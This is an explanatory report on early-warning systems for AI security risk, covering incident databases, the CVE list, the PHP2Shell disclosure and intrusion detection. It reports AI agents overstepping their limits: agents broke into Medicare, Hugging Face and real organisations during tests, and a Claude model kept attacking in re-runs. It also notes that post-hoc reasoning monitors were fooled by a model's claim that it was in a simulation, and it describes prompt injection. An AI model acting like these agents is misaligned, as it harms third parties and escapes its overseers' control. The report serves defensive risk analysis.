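# Early-Warning Systems for AI Security Risk: Incident Databases, Capability Monitoring and the Search for Unknown Threats

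## What an early-warning system is and what AI security risk covers

An early-warning system is a set of instruments, people and procedures for noticing signs of danger and alerting someone who can act before the harm happens or spreads. Governments run such systems for storms, earthquakes and epidemics, and the software and aviation industries have their own. Companies, researchers and legislators are now trying to build them for artificial intelligence. The dangers include break-ins by AI agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision.

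Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. An alert, however accurate, is an early warning only if it reaches someone able to act before the harm occurs. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) therefore goes well beyond detection in its definition, *Early warning system*, which also includes knowledge of the risk, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond alongside monitoring and forecasting. UNDRR adds that a failure in one of these four elements could make the whole system fail.

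### Five steps from sign to response

An early-warning system works in five steps. A person or instrument detects a possible sign of danger, such as an odd entry in a computer log. Someone records it in a form that others can find and compare. When there are too many reports to examine fully, someone triages them, or sorts them by urgency. Someone then warns the people who can act, and they respond, perhaps by repairing a fault or evacuating a beach.

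Different people often carry out different steps. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed that the US Congress set up a system with "finders", who discover what a model can do, "coordinators", who collect and sort the reports, and "defenders", who act on them. They estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. By September 2026 AI companies were looking into "tens of thousands" of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). An office of 15 people could not read that many incident logs, although machines can do some of the sorting, and the logs are a different kind of material from the capability reports in the 2024 proposal.

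### A warning with nobody to receive it

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed an estimated 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, although a warning centre had detected the earthquake that caused it within minutes. According to a timeline from NOAA (2004), the US ocean and weather agency, seismic signals from Sumatra set off alarms at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii at 3:07 p.m. on 25 December, Hawaii time. Seven minutes later, the centre correctly reported in a bulletin that Pacific coasts faced no threat. The first waves hit northern Sumatra at about 3:15. At 4:04, the centre issued a second bulletin that raised the estimated magnitude to 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. Waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand at about 4:45, more than an hour and a half after the first alarm.

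The centre had seismometers but almost no sea-level data from the Indian Ocean, so its staff could not tell whether a wave had formed, and the one gauge available to them gave its first reading at 7:25. The bigger gap was in getting the warning to the countries at risk. The alert reached Indonesia and Australia, which belonged to the Pacific warning system, but India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives were not members. The head of the US National Weather Service explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that his agency lacked contacts in its address book. Eddie Bernard, who then directed a US marine research laboratory, told Jacobson (2014), in *The day that changed tsunami science*, that "there was nobody on the other end of the line" and that the speed of the warning had not been the issue.

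Better instruments alone would have done little for Sri Lanka, which also needed an official who could be reached by telephone and could clear the coast. In northern Sumatra the waves landed about a minute after the first bulletin, so only the last step could have helped, and only if people had known to leave low ground when they felt the shaking. NOAA reports that countries around the Indian Ocean have since set up national centres to receive messages and issue warnings. But when a tsunami struck Indonesia's Mentawai islands in 2010, the warning went out on television to villages where, Jacobson notes, very few residents had electricity.

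Warnings about AI have been misdirected in a similar way. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Governments are still negotiating channels for warning each other. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary said that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026).

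Warning too readily also causes harm. Three months after the 2004 disaster, another earthquake, of magnitude 8.7, struck off Sumatra, and Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Many flee a tsunami that never comes* (2005) describes panic spreading across the Indian Ocean. No destructive wave followed, and tsunami experts were "baffled". An alarm for a real danger is a hit, a real danger that raises no alarm is a miss, and an alarm with no danger behind it is a false alarm. Making an alarm more sensitive usually means fewer misses but more false alarms. Reducing both requires better evidence. For tsunamis, that meant buoys that measure the sea itself, because the size of an earthquake turned out to be a poor guide to the size of the wave.

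### Three kinds of AI security risk

AI security risk covers attacks on AI systems, the misuse of AI to cause harm, and AI agents that exceed their limits. The distinction matters for early warning because the first sign of each tends to appear in a different place.

An attack on an AI system targets the model or the systems around it. A thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. An attacker might also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page obeys them. The organisation that runs the system is usually best placed to notice these attacks.

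Misuse occurs when a person uses a working AI system against somebody else. In November 2026 Canadian officials said that intruders who appeared to be using AI-enabled tools had been active on government networks for several weeks, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data*. In that case the victim noticed signs of the attack. A company that hosts a model can sometimes see misuse earlier, in its own logs. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, has no such logs.

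An AI agent can exceed its limits without a human attacker, by going too far in carrying out a legitimate task. The Medicare break-in is one example. Another is a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when a newspaper asked for comment. The earliest evidence of such incidents is in the operator's own records, and the operator has obvious reasons not to disclose it.

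One event can fall under two of these headings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved both agents exceeding their limits and a breach of the AI industry's infrastructure.

### What counts as a sign, and how much time it gives

An incident is an event that has caused harm or broken a set limit. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, and a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm if people misuse it or fail to control it.

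Definitions of an AI incident vary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. It calls anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an AI hazard, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes near misses among the hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events as incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Several laws use narrower definitions than either. Two collections can therefore contain different events and report different totals without either being wrong.

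Break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models show how the lead time shrinks from one kind of sign to the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

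The dangerous capability was the earliest sign. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills since February 2025, eleven months before the earliest known break-in. A warning at that stage gives defenders the most time, which is why Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted a system built around capabilities rather than incidents. But such a warning is also vague, because a test score cannot show who will be harmed or when.

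The open internet connection was a hazard that existed before any model used it. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every connection before the exercises began could have revealed it. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there was still some time to catch the problem after a run had started, but nobody was watching live. The victims' weak passwords and unprotected access points were vulnerabilities, which their owners could have fixed earlier without knowing anything about Claude.

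A near miss would have been a run in which the model found the open connection and stopped before entering anyone's system. One model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in, so the event was an incident. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Near misses are valuable because the same conditions may turn out worse next time. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

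The victims had no advance warning of the incidents. The three that Anthropic first disclosed went back as far as April 2026, but the company found them on 24 July and began notifying the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that reporting an incident does not prevent the hazard beforehand but can limit further harm. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July did some of that by prompting Anthropic to begin its own review two days later.

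### What the search missed

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic explains in a follow-up assessment that the search had passed over a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found the fourth break-in.

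The company then ran a much broader search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Nearly all of the flagged transcripts were therefore false alarms for serious break-ins, which is normal when searching for something so rare.

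That is fairly good evidence that those records contain no fifth case of this sort, but weaker evidence about anything else. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. It found that they would have missed the worst of the break-ins, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitors also treated this as true.

### Known threats, new forms and unknown threats

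A known threat is one that people have described in enough detail to search for. One example is guessing a weak password, which defenders have had rules against for decades.

Other threats are new forms of a known kind. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is an old idea. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this result more concerning than the break-ins at the big laboratories. A defender who knows about worms knows roughly what harm to expect from an adaptive worm, but a rule written to match one fixed program may not catch it.

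The Claude incidents also belong in this middle group. Anthropic's pre-release tests "did not anticipate them" because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. But Claude pursued the task recklessly and read the evidence in a slanted way, which the company recognised from milder cases it had already published. It concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. That seems right, although it is the more comfortable conclusion for the developer.

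An unknown threat is one that no existing rule, category or test describes. Even a good system for classifying incidents can hide it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme designed before the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to sort incidents by technology would now put most incidents under "other".

Reliable estimates are missing as well. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, separate risk, which people assess by likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. They discuss a guide for policymakers that recommends reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread, neither of which requires a forecast. These measures are sensible, but they help people cope without a warning rather than get one. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts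 because it knew by then to look for signs of internet access, but nobody knows what to search for when a threat is unknown.

### Four questions for any warning system

A machine, an employee, a victim or a bystander may be the first to detect a warning sign. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

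An early-warning system that counts only proven harm as a warning sign will have less to sort than one that also counts hazards and near misses, but it will leave less time to act.

Who must act, and does the warning reach them?

A count of incident reports cannot show what an early-warning system has missed. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that researchers cannot measure risk from incident databases unless they also know how widely people use the AI systems concerned and what share of incidents gets reported. A year with few reports may have been safe, or incidents may have gone unnoticed because nobody was looking in the right place.

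## Software vulnerabilities: the CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database

Software engineers have kept a shared public list of known vulnerabilities, called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), since 1999. It is an obvious candidate to copy for AI because it collects reports from strangers all over the world and helps turn them into alerts that computers can match to the machines at risk.

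Before CVE existed, each security company and research group used its own names for flaws. A customer who owned two scanning programs could not tell whether they checked for the same flaws, and had no easy way to match an alarm from one product to a repair notice from another. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a common list. MITRE published the first version that September, with 321 entries. Each entry held little more than a number, a short description and some references, which was enough for two people to be sure they meant the same flaw.

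### How a flaw becomes a record

A record usually starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. An immediate public report would alert attackers before users had a fix to install. The researcher and the maintainers agree on a date, keep the flaw secret until then (the embargo), and publish the fix and the warning together. Researchers often insist on a time limit, since maintainers might otherwise put off an awkward fix for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, popularised a limit of 90 days.

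A CVE Numbering Authority gives the flaw its number. The CVE Program has authorised several hundred of these bodies, each responsible for a defined range of products. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products, and others are open-source projects, security firms and national agencies. A number such as CVE-2026-109618 consists of a year and a serial number. An authority can reserve a CVE number during the embargo, so the number may exist for weeks before the public learns which flaw it refers to.

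Once the record is public, it also enters the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Analysts add a severity score and a list of the affected products and versions, a process NIST calls enrichment. If the list uses standard product names, a hospital, which may run thousands of programs, can use software to check each new record against its inventory and alert the right technician. Without standard names, someone has to read the description and work out whether the vulnerability affects the hospital.

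### Severity, likelihood and proof of attack

Defenders cannot fix every published flaw at once, and attackers use only a small share of them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, cites research that puts the share between 2% and 7%. The CVE list grew by 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so attackers might ever use roughly 1,000 to 3,400 of the flaws added that year. Defenders have three main signals to help identify them.

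The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 or more counting as critical. The basic score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage this would do to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attack works over the internet or needs physical access, and whether it requires a password or a victim's help. CVSS has optional parts for current threats and local conditions, but databases usually publish the basic score, which doesn't estimate whether anyone will attack.

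The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model maintained by FIRST and trained on records of past attacks. Each day it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 0.02 should draw attacks in that period. The score doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do, and it covers attacks anywhere on the internet rather than those against a particular organisation.

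The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, usually a patch (a software repair). Federal civilian agencies must then apply the remedy by a set date. Because a listing requires evidence that someone has already come under attack, the catalogue gives early warning only to those who have not yet been attacked.

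The three can easily conflict. A flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses may have a severity score of 9.8 but a tiny chance of exploitation. One of middling severity may be added to the KEV catalogue within days if it affects a popular firewall.

### PHP2Shell: two years from first sign to first attack

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the maintainers scored the severity at 9.2 and the security firm watchTowr scored it at 10.0.

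According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer first noticed the problem in 2024 while fixing another issue found by an outside audit. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody could show how. Every fix the team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and stopped and restarted the work over many months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The people who could act had the warning about two years before the first known attack, but they set it aside to work on problems whose effects were already clear.

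Reports in the summer of 2026 confirmed a two-year-old suspicion, and the team could no longer postpone dealing with it. Earlier that year the Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. On 30 July a security firm, Calif, began an audit as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz, a security company that belongs to Google Cloud, described another line of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September. The Foundation sees these reports as part of a wider growth in AI-assisted research, though skilled people ran the audits and it is hard to say how much the tools contributed.

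In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, explains that the PHP project releases source code, but most people get PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or from a company that builds on a distributor's version. All of these suppliers needed the patch in advance. OpenAI and Wiz approached the large cloud hosts where the PHP team knew nobody; the US weather service had lacked contacts in a similar way in 2004. Cloudflare and other firewall companies prepared rules to shield websites whose owners would be slow to update. Including more organisations made the eventual warning more useful, but it also made the vulnerabilities harder to keep secret.

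### The leak

The secret held until around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the target date, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Poireault traces the leak to a pseudonymous user of Hacker News, a technology forum. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later said they had not known of any restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. The firm deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes the video helped others develop attacks. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not bring it forward further because its partners were still packaging the patch.

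Early on the 21st, Chainguard, which distributes hardened versions of open-source software, published its patched version more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified protecting customers at once. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that those reports did not hold up. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the patch "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release", as quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

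Lorenc was right that somebody was trying. Amazon runs decoy servers, or honeypots, which have no real users, so any visitor is suspect. Poireault reports that these decoys received several attempts from about 2 a.m. GMT on the 21st, about 12 hours before the official release. But Amazon's researchers could not tell whether the attempts would have worked on a real system. The evening before, the Foundation had found no working attack among the code in circulation, and Dusch said that several of the supposed demonstrations he checked worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. On that evidence, Chainguard probably protected its own customers a few hours early, but also gave attackers those hours to study the patch while everybody else waited for the official release.

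Amazon also found an earlier attempt, from 17 October, three days before the leak. Nobody has established how the sender knew about the flaws. An insider may have talked, or somebody may have found the fault independently, as Calif and OpenAI both did within two weeks of the audit's start. If AI tools let more people find the same flaw at about the same time, a ten-week embargo becomes riskier, although distributors still need time to prepare.

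### After the release

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna were among many organisations that took websites offline until they could apply the patch. This response was crude, but it worked even before a patch was available.

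The feared wave of break-ins did not follow, at least in October. By the 26th, attackers had sent more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses to one Dutch laboratory's decoys, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Around the same time, Unit 42, the research arm of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

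Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, had described a break-in at servers linked to the US government and blamed it on a Chinese group. CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue that week and gave federal agencies until Thursday to patch. On 30 October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any sites built with the publishing software WordPress.

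The warning surely helped keep the number of PHP2Shell victims small. But Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, because official support covers only the newer versions of PHP, though backported repairs existed for a few of the older ones. If so many systems stayed vulnerable and few were compromised, the flaws must also have been hard to exploit reliably outside a laboratory. A warning that people heed can look afterwards like a false alarm, and nobody can yet tell how much the warning reduced the harm from PHP2Shell and how much the difficulty of exploiting it did. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the PHP2Shell patch had left a gap.

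The standard signals gave defenders little extra warning in this case. The high severity scores correctly reflected the possible damage but were poor guides to how many attacks would succeed. EPSS covers only published records, and attack attempts began in large numbers within an hour of publication. The KEV listing came more than a week after the first attempt on Amazon's decoys. Defenders got nearly all their lead time from the private work before 21 October, when distributors and firewall companies prepared.

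### More flaws than analysts

A backlog of records without enrichment built up at the NVD from early 2024, and NIST never cleared it. NIST (2026) announced that submissions had increased 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Even if all of those records had been from 2025 rather than the backlog, about 6,000 of that year's records would not have been enriched.

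NIST's figure of 263% growth may be too high. The CVE list gained roughly 18,300 records in 2020 and 48,171 in 2025, an increase of about 163%. The 2025 number is about 263% of the 2020 number, so NIST may have confused the two percentages, or it may count submissions differently. Either way, submissions grew far beyond what its analysts could handle. In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

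On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It still lists them all, but its analysts now give priority to three groups, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*: flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers and network controls. NIST moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had already supplied one. When a software company numbers its own flaws, the company's severity score will therefore often be the only one in the database.

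This triage is a reasonable response to a shortage of staff. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss flaws with a high impact, and invites users to request enrichment by email. But users have to know about a flaw to ask, and entries that haven't been enriched lack the product list that would help them see which flaws are relevant. The criteria also favour dangers that people already recognise, because one depends on past attacks and the others on where software is used today. The 2021 categories do not mention AI models or agents, so a flaw in a new AI tool gets priority only if the tool fits another category, the government uses it, or somebody has already exploited the flaw.

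### How much of the growth comes from AI

AI-assisted discovery cannot explain most of the rise up to 2025. Much of the rise happened before language models could find serious flaws in large programs, and the NVD's backlog dates from early 2024. Part of the rise comes from changes in who issues CVE numbers and what they issue them for. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a numbering authority in February 2024 and have since issued thousands of CVEs, because they number almost any bug fix that might affect security. The list can therefore grow because record-keeping is more thorough as well as because there is more danger.

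The evidence that AI is driving growth in CVEs is stronger for 2026, but still mostly anecdotal. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April that discovery tools based on language models were largely responsible for growth in the number of product identifiers his team handles, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Program's board, warned that a surge of AI-fuelled reports was straining the programme. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 new CVEs for 2026, a rise of 45.6%. His forecast did not account for Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which their developers had promoted as able to find flaws at scale. None of these figures separates the flaws that AI found from the rest, and a CVE record need not state how a flaw was found.

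By its own count, the PHP team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October 2026 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, nearly seven for every CVE. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors does this work. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the reported flaw before giving a verdict. AI helps the team group reports that share a cause, but it has reduced the effort of finding flaws, and of claiming to have found them, much faster than the effort of checking and repairing them. PHP2Shell arrived while the team was working through these reports.

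### Who pays for the list

CVE nearly stopped in April 2025. MITRE runs the list under a US government contract, and on 15 April it warned the CVE board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last minute. Board members announced an independent CVE Foundation to end the programme's dependence on a single government. But a year later MITRE was still running the list, largely on US federal money, and Help Net Security described "renewed uncertainty" about its future.

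European bodies have built partial alternatives. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, started GCVE in April 2025, which lets participating organisations issue vulnerability numbers without going through a central authority. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database the following month. Both refer back to CVE numbers, so they serve more as backups than as replacements. In April 2026, ENISA was also becoming a top-level root of the CVE Program, one of the bodies that oversee other numbering authorities. Its official Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho told Help Net Security that a service of this importance should not depend on a "single point of failure".

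By October 2026 none of this had displaced CVE as the shared way to identify vulnerabilities. PHP's maintainers, Amazon's researchers and CISA all used the same two CVE numbers for PHP2Shell. Independent lists would protect against another funding crisis, but if they stopped cross-referencing each other, defenders would again struggle to tell whether different lists described the same flaw, as they did in the 1990s.

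### Whether AI could use the same model

Several parts of the CVE system would carry over well to AI. AI developers, governments and outside researchers need common names for what they find, just as security companies did in 1999, and CVE already covers ordinary flaws in the software around AI models. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let an outsider obtain private data through hidden instructions in an email. The flaw fitted the list because it had a product name, an owner and a fix.

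Microsoft repaired its product, but nearly every language model, whoever made it, remains open to such prompt injection. A record for this general weakness would have to list too many products to be useful, and it would have no patch. Developers can train a model to resist more often, which is worth doing, but a model that is fooled one time in a hundred is still open to an attacker who tries a thousand times. The specialised databases of weaknesses in AI models have to work around these problems. People who disclose a dangerous capability face another difficulty, because the skill that lets a model break into a network may be the one that customers pay for.

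Reports about AI models are also harder to reproduce. The PHP team can run a demonstration against a specific version of the software and see whether it works. A hosted AI model may give different answers to the same request, and its developer may change it without changing its name. A copy of an open-weight model stays the same, but the developer cannot make anyone replace it with a safer version. Software has a milder form of this problem, as the many unsupported copies of PHP show.

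The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models involved a mistaken internet connection, the victims' weak passwords and the model's recklessness. A CVE-style list would leave out all three, because none was a flaw in a particular version of a product that other customers could patch. Such a list would therefore have given little warning before the break-ins.

CVE depends on someone finding a flaw first. This is less limiting for software than it may seem, because an undiscovered flaw is usually of a known kind, and only its location is unknown. PHP2Shell came from an old and well-understood kind of programming error, and auditors who knew that kind of error needed 12 days to prove that it was dangerous. They would not have had that knowledge to start from if the threat had been unlike anything on the list. The earliest public trace of an outsider using PHP2Shell is a request that reached Amazon's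 decoy on 17 October, when there was no public record to compare it with. Amazon announced the finding only after the patches were out, when its researchers knew what to look for in their logs.

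## Intrusion detection: searching for attacks no one has seen before

Intrusion detection means searching the records of a computer or network for signs of a break-in. A detection system examines what visitors and programs are doing, so it could in principle catch an attack through a flaw that nobody has reported and that is therefore missing from the CVE list. Researchers have been trying to build such systems since about 1980, mostly by matching known attack patterns or looking for unusual behaviour.

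### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

Signature detection compares each record with a list of patterns, called signatures, that identify known attacks. A signature might be a string of bytes from a virus or the internet address from which a criminal group controls its software. The comparison is fast, and each alarm comes with an explanation because the signature was written for a known threat. But an attack that matches no signature goes undetected. Broader signatures catch more variants of an attack but also flag more innocent traffic. Attackers can also buy the same detection products that defenders use and adjust their methods until they raise no alarm.

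In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the alternative, anomaly detection, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She reasoned that anyone who exploits a system has to use it abnormally. Her model profiles each user's ordinary activity, such as how often they enter a wrong password or how much processor time they use, and flags departures from it.

One of her statistical tests uses the mean and standard deviation of past measurements, and flags any new value more than a chosen number of standard deviations, d, from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of ordinary values lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. When d is 4, that limit is 6.25%, or up to 62,500 false alarms in a million records, though most real measurements would exceed this threshold much less often.

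Anomaly detection can expose a thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies thousands of files at night, even though each action is permitted and matches no signature. It can miss an intruder who behaves much like the real user, who was already inside when the system recorded what was normal, or who changes habits slowly enough for the system to adapt. It can also raise false alarms, because people often do unusual things for innocent reasons.

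### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a small office that has a few dozen computers. Axelsson assumed that the computers produced a million log records a day and suffered two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate, the share of records that contain traces of an attack, was therefore 20 in a million.

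Suppose that a detector flags every attack record and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, so that it wrongly flags one harmless record in every 100,000. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

= 0.00002 × 1 ÷ [0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001] ≈ 0.67

Counting gives the same result. The 20 attack records produce 20 alarms, and the other 999,980 produce about ten, so a third of the alarms are false. The table shows the results for less accurate detectors.

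| Attack records caught | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

When attack records are rare enough, 98% of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless record in 1,000. Missing 30% of the attack records reduces the reliability of alarms much less than a hundredfold rise in the false alarm rate does.

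In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of an attack before the alarm, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false alarm rate. In Axelsson's office, the odds start at about 1 to 50,000. If the system detects every attack, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises the odds to about 2 to 1, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 raises them to only about 1 to 50.

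An intrusion detection system's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms its operator will tolerate. Axelsson assumed that one security officer, probably with other duties, might tolerate a system in which half the alarms were false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system with far fewer false alarms than that. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

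A lack of alarms is also less reassuring than it seems. In Axelsson's office, a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but 99.998% of all records would be harmless even with the detector off.

His numbers are assumptions, and they fit a quick attack better than a long one. An intruder who stays for months leaves far more than ten records, which gives defenders more chances to detect the attack. Combining independent signs also helps. If two detectors each catch every attack, and each has an independent false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an alarm from both raises the odds of an attack from 1:50,000 to 20:1. In practice the false alarms may not be independent, because the same software update may set off both detectors.

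Axelsson compared his requirement with the few published tests. The anomaly detectors, which were meant to catch new attacks, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, and some were a thousand times too high. The best signature detectors came close to meeting his requirement, but in a large trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency, their detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

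### Why machine learning struggled

By 2010, machine learning was filtering spam and recommending books. Yet in *Outside the Closed World*, Berkeley network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that organisations rarely used it to detect intrusions, despite many promising academic results.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things that do not belong. A spam filter trains on large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector typically has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. But unusual traffic is not necessarily malicious, and a badly configured printer may behave more strangely than an intruder.

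Normal activity also varies enormously and keeps changing. A new video service or a change in working hours can make last month's profile wrong. Retraining the detector often helps, but it also gives a patient attacker the chance to get malicious activity counted as normal.

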